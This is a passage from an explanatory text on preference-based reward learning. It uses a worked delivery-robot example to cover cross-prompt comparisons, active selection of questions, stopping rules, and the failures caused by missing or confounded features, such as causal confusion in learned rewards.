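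Steps 3 and 4 are easy to follow with the delivery robot, if waiting at the depot scores zero on every feature. Take the policy A and F as the benchmark, with a value of 5.8, and let ε be 0.3. The person compares B and F, worth 3.4, with three mixtures:

| α | Value of the mixture | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | Prefers B and F |
| 0.75 | 4.35 | Prefers the mixture |
| 0.625 | 3.625 | Indistinguishable |

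The answers to three similar questions put the value of the policy A and E at 0.875 of the benchmark's. With the benchmark's value set to 5.8, the equations give the weights (−1.11, −3.02, 10.39), close to the true weights (−1, −3, 10). The six answers also determine the goal weight, because some of the mixtures' episodes end without a delivery.

In general, the method needs on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons. The better of Shao and colleagues' two bounds on the value loss grows with the cube root of ε, so halving the bound requires the person to notice differences one eighth as large. The calculation also assumes that people judge a gamble by its average. Someone who particularly dislikes the risk of no delivery would give different answers, so the algorithm would infer the wrong weights.

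Shao and colleagues define a policy's value from one fixed starting state. This definition also covers random starts if we add an artificial first state from which each episode moves to a depot at random.

Because a policy written as a table of states and actions means little to most people, Shao and colleagues show them a small set of trajectories with percentages attached. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points, so a policy needs at most k + 1 trajectories to represent its feature expectation exactly. In their example, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and 3 hours the other 10%, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, but a single trip wouldn't show this, and a small random sample of drives might not include an accident.

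The set preserves only the averages of the features. A robot with three features and fifty depots needs at most four trajectories, so the person may never see most of the depots. If so, they couldn't object to anything there that the features leave out.

### Prompts as starting states

In language-model training, the prompt is the starting state and p0 is the distribution of prompts. People usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would cancel in the comparison. A recipe that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a proof that scores 3, because they answer different prompts.

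Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for also comparing answers to different prompts, mainly because answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, which makes labeling mistakes likely. Suppose the scores of answers to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 1, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average score also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, they label 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly.

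More correct labels don't necessarily make a better reward model, because some may only reflect that one prompt is easier to answer well. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by training reward models on 40,000 comparisons and using them to pick the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Cross-prompt training gave better picks. The advantage was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when one was much better. However, the judge in these experiments was another reward model, which scored every answer on a common scale. A person may have no stable opinion on whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation, or may judge each against how well that task could have been done.

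Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when the prompts change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly on human prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The new prompts may explain only part of the drop, because models must now pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A model that gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the best of four 73% of the time.

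*RMGAP* (2026) gives a cleaner test because it keeps the answers the same and changes the prompt. It starts with four answers in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one, then two paraphrases of that prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 70% of pairs (guessing would give 50%), and it averaged 78% on RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. It seems to score an answer's general quality more accurately than its fit to a particular prompt, although a language model decided which answer fitted which prompt.

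Prompts unlike those in the reward model's data can also disrupt training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that they often led to instability or even collapse. The developers reused prompts from that data instead, leaving out mathematics and competitive programming, where they had more reliable ways to check answers. In early experiments, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered performance on the AIME25 mathematics benchmark by 2%. Reusing prompts avoids this mismatch during training, but users will still bring other prompts.

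The choice of test prompts matters for the same reason. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies the reward model only to the training prompts, so its accuracy on a benchmark with different prompts may be misleading. Likewise, the delivery robot's reward model could score perfectly on comparisons from s1 and still be inaccurate on comparisons from s2.

These experiments use neural reward models, whose features may work badly on unfamiliar prompts, so they don't show how much of the trouble comes from wrong weights alone. For linear rewards, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that performance carries over to new data, but only if the training data cover the features well enough.

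*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) looks for algorithms with guarantees that hold when the task in use differs from the one in the preference data. Distributionally robust training generally prepares for the worst case among a range of plausible distributions. This can give more weight to a rare starting state from which people have already compared routes. But if nobody has compared E with F, reweighting the answers from s1 will not show which route to take from s2.

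## Choosing which trajectories to compare

Many pairs of trajectories are not worth asking about because the answer is already predictable. Suppose the delivery robot's road weight is known to be −1 and its goal weight 10, and error-free answers have narrowed the penalty for a muddy step to between 1.5 and 6. The trajectories A, B, E, F and G form ten pairs. For eight of them, every penalty in that range implies the same answer. Only the comparisons of A with F and B with E could still go either way, so a program that picks a pair at random has a four in five chance of learning nothing from the answer.

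Active learning algorithms use the answers so far to choose the next question, but this doesn't always help much. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) notes that choosing questions uniformly at random is competitive when the available feature vectors cover the space almost evenly.

### Removing volume from the feasible set

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed asking the question whose answer removes the most volume from the space of possible weights. If people make no errors, a question splits the feasible set into shares v and 1 − v. The true weights lie in the first part with probability v, and the answer then removes the second part. The expected share removed is therefore

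v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v = 2v(1 − v),

which is largest when the question cuts the set in half. If every mud penalty from 1.5 to 6 is equally likely, comparing A with F cuts the range at 2 and removes 20% of it on average. Comparing B with E cuts it at 3.5 and removes 49%, so B with E is the better question.

If people do make errors, an answer only makes some weights less probable. The algorithm draws M weight vectors from the posterior and averages the probability of each answer q over them. Call this average p̄(q). The volume removal score is

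1 − Σ p̄(q)²,

which is again 2p̄(1 − p̄) for a choice between two trajectories.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, where it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for them.

Two years later, Bıyık and colleagues showed that a question can get the highest possible score even when the algorithm can learn nothing from the answer. The averages p̄(q) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, and the score highest, when they are all equal. This happens when the two trajectories are identical, because every weight vector then gives each a probability of 1/2. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets stuck on some other question before finding one like this.

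Two different trajectories may still be too similar for a person to compare. Suppose a robot needs to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and considers all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues' alternative is to maximise the mutual information between the answer and the weights. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of w, and one can also write it as

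H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w).

The first term measures the algorithm's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be even if their reward weights were fixed. A good question is one whose answer the algorithm can't predict but the person can give confidently. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero, its minimum.

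With M sampled weight vectors, the estimate is

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [ M P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ].

Suppose the delivery robot has only two candidates left, the true weights (−1, −3, 10) and the weights (−1, −1, 10), under which mud is no worse than road. They are equally likely, and β = 1. For the question "A or B?", the calculation goes as follows:

1. Under the true weights, A's return is higher by 3, so the person picks A with probability 0.953. Under the other weights it is lower by 1, so the probability is 0.269.
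2. The average probability is 0.611 for A and 0.389 for B.
3. Each combination of answer and weights contributes P × log₂(P / average):

| Answer | Weights | P | P / average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −3, 10) | 0.953 | 1.560 | 0.611 |
| A | (−1, −1, 10) | 0.269 | 0.440 | −0.318 |
| B | (−1, −3, 10) | 0.047 | 0.122 | −0.144 |
| B | (−1, −1, 10) | 0.731 | 1.878 | 0.665 |

4. The contributions add up to 0.813. Dividing by M = 2 gives a gain of 0.41 bits.

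The two rules rank the robot's possible questions differently:

| Question | P(first), true weights | P(first), other weights | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| A or F | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| F or E | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.01 |
| A or A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Volume removal ranks the comparison of A with F highest, tied with the useless question. Both candidate weight vectors give A and F nearly the same return, so people would often answer wrongly. Information gain ranks the comparison of A with B highest, and people can answer that one more reliably.

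Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions, and information gain learned faster on all four. Its questions produced far fewer wrong answers than volume removal questions, though only slightly fewer than random questions. In a user study with 15 people on two simulations and 12 on a real robot, each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. They rated the information gain questions easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

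Both rules choose one question at a time, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. A theorem guarantees that this greedy approach gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it can ask log(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95% takes about three times as many questions, so the theorem doesn't show that a few questions will be enough.

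### Disagreement among weights that fit

Another approach is to look for two weight vectors that both fit the answers well but lead to different behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues include such a rule in their software library and credit it to Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer. The rule searches for two weight vectors that are both likely and far apart, plans the best trajectory for each, and has the person compare the two. From s1, A is best under the weights (−1, −3, 10) and B is best under (−1, −1, 10), so this rule also selects A and B for comparison.

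The library has a related rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, based on how much value the robot would lose by following the plan for one weight vector when the other is true. Taking B under the true weights loses 3, and taking A under the other weights loses 1.

These rules suit a designer who wants good behaviour on a particular map rather than accurate weights. If the mud penalty is known to be between 1.5 and 6, every feasible weight vector gives the same best routes. An algorithm that maximizes information gain would still select B and E for comparison because the answer narrows the weights, but this is only useful if the robot will later work somewhere else.

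### Experimental design on feature differences

Statisticians have long planned experiments by looking at the measurements alone, before seeing any results. For comparisons, each question adds its feature difference z to a k-by-k matrix

V = λI + Σ zzᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant that keeps V invertible. The larger V is in some direction, the more precisely the answers determine the weights in that direction. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Adding one question changes the determinant by a simple factor:

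det(V + zzᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + zᵀV⁻¹z).

A greedy algorithm therefore picks the pair of trajectories with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, which measures the uncertainty in their predicted margin. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a D-optimal design to limit the largest such value over all possible questions.

With λ = 1, the greedy rule makes these choices from the robot's ten pairs:

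| Step | Pair | Feature difference | zᵀV⁻¹z | Chance of the likelier answer (true weights, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and E | (−7, 2, 0) | 53 | 0.73 |
| 2 | B and G | (−4, 2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | A and E | (−4, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.98 |

The rule avoids repetition well. E with F starts at 37 but falls to 1.1 after the first question, because its feature difference points in almost the same direction as that of B with E. However, the second and third questions have almost certain answers under the true weights. The answer to B with G is useful if the robot has no estimate of the goal's value, but repeating the question after that would add almost nothing.

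*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) corrects for this by using the Fisher information, Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ, which is the Hessian from maximum-likelihood estimation. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.20 for B with E, 0.018 for A with E and 0.0003 for B with G. According to the paper, a design without this factor is not guaranteed to be optimal. Because p depends on the unknown weights, the algorithm has to use its current estimate of them and revise the plan as answers come in.

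Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) deliberately leave the factor out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because V and its inverse take little computation to update. As a result, their bound on the value lost while learning grows with the square root of the largest possible 1/(p(1 − p)). If the comparisons include one as lopsided as A with G, that square root is at least 245.

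*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a different correction and divides the uncertainty about a margin by the size of the margin. If the aim is to predict which trajectory is better, an error of 2 doesn't matter when the margin is 11 but can lead to the wrong prediction when it is 1. The algorithm needs more precision about close pairs, although it can get some of that precision by asking about other pairs with related features.

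### Where the candidate pairs come from

The simplest source of candidate pairs is a stored pool. In their main simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs by taking random actions and scored them all. Sadigh and colleagues instead used optimisation to construct trajectories that obey the system's dynamics. This allows more variety, but the search can stop at a poor local optimum. In some methods, people compare imagined trajectories described only by their features, so no planner is needed.

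A pool may contain no pair that would narrow the estimate further. Suppose the robot has narrowed the mud penalty to between 2 and 3.5, and none of its ten pairs splits that range. A new map that offers a choice between two muddy steps and five extra road steps would split it at 2.5.

Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, automate this. Their method, CRED, has two nested loops:

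1. Propose a change to the environment, such as turning grass into gravel.
2. Sample weight vectors from the posterior and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory for each of them in the new environment.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose a more promising environment, and repeat. After a set number of rounds, ask the best question found.

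Unlike the coverage algorithm for choosing maps, CRED does not require the right answers in advance, but it assumes that the same weights apply in every imagined environment.

With ten simulated users, CRED converged within 15 questions, while choosing from a stored pool of random trajectories took about 25 and did not always converge. In new grid worlds, policies trained on CRED's rewards fell 0.7% short of the best possible reward on average, compared with 4.4% for the stored pool. Each half of the method did worse alone, with a shortfall of 4.5% for sampling diverse weights and 4.8% for changing the environment.

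In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) then tested it on 25 people, who answered six questions per method in each of two tasks. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as a robot arm not passing over electronics, so that they could compare the learned reward with a correct one. The table gives the median correlation between the two rewards.

| Method | Tabletop | Delivery route |
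|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, but the other advantages were. People also found CRED's questions easier. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED, perhaps because they did not have to reach the goal and so varied more. But people found such trajectories hard to interpret, a problem that tests with simulated users cannot detect. CRED's main drawback is computing time, because every proposed environment requires a new plan for each sampled weight vector.

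### Asking several questions at once

Calculating each question after the previous answer keeps the person waiting. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed generating questions in batches. This saves time per question but usually takes more questions in total, because the later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to the earlier ones.

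The few highest-scoring questions make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. One way to avoid this is to start with a larger set of high-scoring questions and thin it out. Successive elimination does this by repeatedly removing the lower-scoring of the two most similar questions until the batch is the right size. Bıyık and colleagues report that successive elimination often needs the fewest answers among the simple methods.

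A more formal approach uses a determinantal point process, which gives each possible batch a probability that rises with the scores of its questions and falls with their similarity. The algorithm then looks for the most probable batch. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* reports the best performance with this method, but recommends faster approximations for large batches or to avoid tuning the method's settings.

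Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the determinant of V to decide when to start and end a batch of questions. Their algorithm collects pairs of trajectories, without asking about them, until asking about all of them would raise the determinant by a set factor. It then picks questions greedily and stops once they have raised the determinant as much as asking about every collected pair once would have. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with answers generated from the task's own reward function, this version performed best and needed far fewer answers than asking about every pair. Theory shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can reduce the number of answers needed by more than a constant factor.

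### When to stop

A program can stop after a fixed number of questions, or it can stop when no remaining question is informative enough. Bıyık and colleagues derive a rule for the second approach. The program assigns each question a penalty in bits, subtracts it from the question's information gain, and stops when every result is negative.

Suppose each question costs the delivery robot's owner 0.1 bits, and everyone asked to choose between A and B picks A. Starting from the two equally likely candidates, the gain from the next question develops as follows:

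| Answers so far | Probability of the true weights | Gain from the next question (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The robot stops after three answers. This assumes the answers are independent, so the robot should ask different people or vary the routes.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal. The proof is short:

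1. Earlier answers can only reduce the average gain from a later question, so a series of questions gains at most the sum of what each would gain if asked now.
2. None of them gains more, after its cost, than the best question available now.
3. If that best result is negative, the total for any series is negative too.

The first step holds for a list of questions fixed in advance. If the algorithm picks each question after seeing the last answer, it can use early answers to choose more useful later questions, so the series can gain more than the sum. The rule may therefore stop somewhat too early.

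A more practical problem is that someone has to decide how many bits of information a question must provide to justify the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this threshold by simulating 100 users, and the rule then stopped at close to the best moment for 100 other simulated users. Real users may differ more from those used to set the threshold. The threshold can also vary between questions, for example to favour pairs that differ mostly in one feature.

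### Letting a language model screen the questions

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to predict whether a person will be able to answer a question, based on their earlier comments about which questions were difficult. The algorithm ranks the possible questions by a score, goes down the list, and asks the first one that the model predicts the person can answer.

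On a route-planning task with simulated people, the screening raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. But about 64% of all possible questions were answerable, so picking at random would have done better on this measure. The ranking seems to be the cause. Mahmud and colleagues write the score as the average over w of 1 − max(P, 1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first trajectory. This score is high when the person would be unsure, and information gain subtracts that uncertainty. In the two-candidate example, the score is 0.16 for A with B, 0.27 for A with F, and the maximum of 0.5 for two identical trajectories.

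Screening still made learning more accurate than ranking alone. In a second task, a simulated household, only about 20% of the top-ranked questions were answerable, and screening yielded only two or three more answers per 30 questions. The language model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models, so a current model might screen better. A better ranking would also leave fewer unanswerable questions to screen out.

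### Aiming at what the person taught badly

Merker and colleagues address a problem with robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from questions: people can't attend to everything at once while demonstrating. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The posterior from those demonstrations then puts high probability on the wrong weight for that distance, and the robot must use its first questions to correct the error.

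Their method first sorts the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations to find the badly taught ones and a language model's votes to find the irrelevant ones. It then builds a Gaussian prior that treats each group differently:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and covariance learned from the demonstrations.
- For badly taught features, it is flat, so the demonstrations have no influence and the answers alone set the weight.
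- For irrelevant features, it is centred on zero, and more tightly so when the language model's votes agree.

The selection rule is ordinary information gain. Most of the uncertainty is now about the badly taught features, so the rule automatically favors questions about them.

The robot can also tell the person which feature it is asking about, for instance by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking them to focus on that. The algorithm then sets β to zero for all other features when it interprets the answer.

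Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes with a robot arm in which one or two of four relevant features had been badly taught, giving 20 combinations in all. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. The new prior, without explanations, beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over all combinations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, when the robot had learned badly both how far to stay from a person and where to point a utensil. Most of the gain seems to come from discarding the misleading evidence, since a version that only corrected the irrelevant features improved less. However, if the method wrongly labels a well-taught feature as badly taught, it discards good evidence that must then be collected again through further questions.

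In the simulations, explanations helped at first but could hurt later. When one feature was taught badly, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. This can happen with the delivery robot if people look only at mud and choose A over B because A has none. Their answer shows that mud is bad, but it no longer shows that a muddy step is more than 1.5 times as bad as a road step. More such answers strengthen the evidence that mud matters, so the algorithm increases mud's weight. Because Merker and colleagues limit the length of w to 1, the other weights have to shrink, and the answers don't contain the information needed to correct the balance.

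In the user study, 12 people each tried both the old and the new prior, with and without explanations. They answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The new prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found questions with explanations easier to answer and less work, but did not significantly prefer them overall. One participant liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features themselves.

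Explanations may have worked better here than in simulation because the simulated people attended to every feature equally even without an explanation, while real people probably didn't. But the study was easier than actual use because the researchers gave the algorithm the correct sorting of the features and told participants the four goals of the task. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again once the neglected feature is settled, though they have not tested when to do so or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

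## Choosing the features and finding the wrong ones

Well-chosen questions improve the weights, but only on features the robot already has. If the delivery robot's features don't distinguish mud from road, no comparison will teach it to avoid mud. A feature map can go wrong in four ways. It can lack a feature that matters to the person, include an irrelevant one that happens to correlate with the right answer, contain two features that always change together, or measure its features on badly matched scales.

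### A missing feature

Suppose the designer merges road and mud into a single "step" feature. Let s be the difference in steps between two trajectories, so that s = z_road + z_mud. Under the true weights, the margin is

−z_road − 3z_mud + 10z_goal = −s − 2z_mud + 10z_goal.

The merged model has no term for −2z_mud, so the fitting procedure attributes part of it to the number of steps. This is easiest to see if people report the margins exactly, all routes reach the goal, and the designer uses least squares:

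1. The fitted step weight is Σ(s × margin) / Σs².
2. Putting −s − 2z_mud in place of the margin gives −1 − 2 × Σ(s × z_mud) / Σs².
3. A minus B has s = 1 and z_mud = −2, while F minus E has s = −5 and z_mud = 1. The last fraction is therefore −7/26, and the step weight is −0.46.

Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. It depends on which questions the designer asked as well as on what the person wants.

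Choices are distorted in a similar way. For the earlier set of 40 answers, the most likely step weight is −0.15.

| Comparison | Difference in steps | Observed share | Share under the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 80% | 46% |
| F over E | −5 | 75% | 68% |

The robot now takes the shortest route from each depot, B and F, and the value of its policy falls from 5.8 to 3.4. Asking the same questions a thousand more times would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate near −0.15, so the designer would become more confident in a wrong weight.

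No step weight fits both majorities, because preferring A to B requires a positive weight and preferring F to E requires a negative one. The merged model also can't account for a preference for F over B. Both have three steps and a goal entry, so it predicts an even split whatever the weights. But people with the true weights who judge by total return choose F 88% of the time at β = 1.

Even the sign of the step weight depends on how often the designer asks each question. If people answer each question in the same proportions but the designer asks about A and B more than 4.2 times as often as about E and F, the fitted weight becomes positive, and the robot drives around forever.

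### Features that move together, and their units

Suppose the training map has hedges beside every muddy stretch and nowhere else, and the designer adds a feature that counts steps beside a hedge. People don't care about hedges. The two counts are equal in every comparison, so the answers determine only that w_mud + w_hedge = −3. The rank check described earlier would reveal this before anyone answered a question.

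A ridge penalty picks the smallest weights that fit, which are −1.5 for mud and −1.5 for hedges. On a new map where the mud on route B has no hedge beside it, routes A and B both have a learned return of 6. Adding a single hedge beside route A lowers its learned return, so the robot takes route B through the mud.

The choice of units can make this worse. If the designer measures hedges in metres and each step is ten metres long, the condition becomes w_mud + 10w_hedge = −3. The smallest weights are now −0.03 for mud and −0.30 per metre of hedge, so 99% of the penalty falls on the irrelevant feature.

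Changing a feature's units doesn't change the reward fitted by unpenalised maximum likelihood if the answers determine every weight, because the weight rescales to compensate. But a ridge penalty, a limit on the length of w and the bounds in a linear program all depend on units. Dividing each feature by its typical size prevents an arbitrary choice of units from affecting the result. Katz and colleagues scaled their hand-written driving features to have an average size of at most 1, and gave their learned feature a similar range.

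### Rewards that predict well and lead to bad behaviour

Causal confusion occurs when a model learns to depend on a coincidence in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when the model is a learned reward. It cites a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

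If the learned weights differ from the true ones by e, the estimated return of a trajectory is off by e·Φ(τ). An error of 0.1 in the weight on a robot arm's speed has little effect on the estimated returns if the arm moves slowly in every comparison. But a planner that maximises the learned reward can make the arm spin, and the error in the return then grows with the arm's speed.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this in three simulated tasks. For each task, they generated 52,326 error-free preferences from a known reward, fitted a neural network to them, and trained a policy on the learned reward.

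| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy trained on it than for the successful policy. Policy training had therefore optimized the reward, but the reward was wrong.

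In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data. In the feeding task, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to minimise the signed distance to the mouth instead of its absolute value. This made behind the patient's head the best place for the spoon. Removing irrelevant features greatly improved reaching but did not help feeding, because the network had learned the wrong function of a relevant feature, distance to the mouth.

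A missing feature did even more damage. When the reward model could observe everything relevant to feeding, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. When it could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the failures came from the information missing from the reward model.

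In the itch-scratching task, adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant features all failed. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a feature for whether the robot had completed a scratch. The network's existing inputs already contained the information needed to compute this feature, but the network had not learned to do so. This supports using a few high-level features, provided no important ones are missing.

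These results came from neural rewards and simulated preferences, so the success rates do not apply to linear rewards with a handful of features, but the failures could still occur there. For example, a linear reward whose only feature is the signed distance cannot express "close to the mouth".

### Reproducing the failure and adding reasons

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) reproduced causal confusion with two cubes. A simulated person always prefers the robot to handle the larger cube, which has the same colour in every training comparison for a given task. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy on picking up a cube fell from 98% to 54% when the model received numerical states, and from 83% to 17% when it received images. Accuracy on pushing with numerical states fell only from 100% to 99%.

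Their remedy is to ask for a reason along with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ. The method splits the trajectory's learned features into a part along ψ,

φ_∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

and a remainder at right angles to it. Training then requires the first part to explain the choice and, in the stricter version, the remainder to give both trajectories the same reward.

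Much of the improvement with images came from more varied data. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so training one model on all four broke the link between size and colour. This raised accuracy after the swap from 17% to 53% for picking and from 5% to 59% for pulling. Adding reasons under the stricter version brought the figures to 96% and 98%. With numerical states the gains were smaller, and adding reasons lowered accuracy for pulling from 91% to 86%.

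The method still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But a program wrote the reasons, and they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect. A reason also shows that a feature such as size matters, but not how much. The same weakness appeared when robots directed people's attention to one feature.

### Checking the features

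A reward model's overall accuracy on new comparisons is a poor check if those comparisons come from the same source as the training data. In one of Tien and colleagues' tests, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to a worse policy than one with 98.5%. Three other checks are more informative.

The first is to group held-out comparisons by their difference in each feature, including features the designer considered but didn't use, and compare the predicted and observed shares in each group. The merged model's error is largest for the comparison of A with B, which also differ most in mud. To separate two features that usually agree, the designer needs comparisons where they conflict, such as a large blue box against a small red one, and has to create them if there are none.

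The second check looks for answers that no weights can explain. If people answer the same questions repeatedly, the observed shares set a minimum for the loss that any model could achieve:

1. For the robot's 40 answers, the minimum is 21.3.
2. The merged model's best loss is 26.3.
3. If the merged model were correct, twice the gap would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because there are two pairs and one fitted weight. Twice the gap is 10.1, and a value that large would occur about 0.15% of the time.

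This test needs more distinct pairs than weights. With separate weights for road and mud, for example, two pairs would always fit perfectly. A poor fit can also arise because people judge by regret instead of partial return, or because they disagree with each other, so it doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

The third check is to refit the weights on different subsets of the questions, for example one subset per depot. If a weight's sign changes between subsets, that suggests a missing feature, two features that nearly always change together, or too few answers. In the merged model, the step weight is positive when the designer uses only the comparison of A with B and negative when they use only the comparison of F with E.

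None of these checks can reveal a problem that never affected the comparisons. For example, if no trajectory in the data takes the spoon behind the patient's head, signed and absolute distance predict the same answers.

### Designing features by hand

Shi and Knox propose a procedure for choosing features. The designer lists the objectives of a task and repeatedly asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable, such as trip duration, for each basic objective.

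Such a list often contains redundant features, which the next step removes using a graph of causes and effects. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. If the numbers of road and muddy steps are the only causes of a delivery's duration, selecting those two covers duration, so the designer can leave it out. Finding the set with the lowest total weight that covers everything important is equivalent to a standard network problem that a max-flow algorithm solves efficiently.

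Coverage guarantees that the selected features determine the omitted one, but not that a weighted sum of them can replace it. If a person minds only deliveries that take longer than ten minutes, for example, no weights on road and mud steps can express that preference. And if traffic lights also delay the robot but nobody put them in the graph, the reward again lacks a feature. Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm is correct but do not test the procedure on people.

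### Teaching one feature at a time

People can also teach a robot a feature directly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that demonstrations of a task are a poor way to teach features, because the robot has to work out which features matter and how to combine them at the same time. For example, someone who shows a robot how to keep a cup away from a laptop may also happen to keep the cup upright.

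In one method, a person teaches a robot a feature by moving its arm from a state where the feature is strongest to one where it is absent. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the arm directly above it and move the arm away. The person doesn't have to score any state, because the algorithm assumes only that the feature decreases along the path. A path with 20 states gives 190 pairs in which the earlier state has more of the feature, and a neural network learns the feature from these pairs. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, corrections or other feedback.

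When an expert taught a real robot arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. Rewards built on them needed less data and generalised better than a neural reward learned directly from the raw state. The evidence from novices is weaker. Because of the pandemic, they taught a simulated arm online, which made their input noisier. Their features were still informative, but when Bobu and colleagues built rewards from them, the advantage over the neural reward was less clear. Some features, such as slowing down near objects, are also hard to demonstrate well.

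*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) uses a language model to detect when a feature is missing and define a new one without human input. The robot then needs only a few demonstrations to learn the reward.

### Learning features from the comparisons

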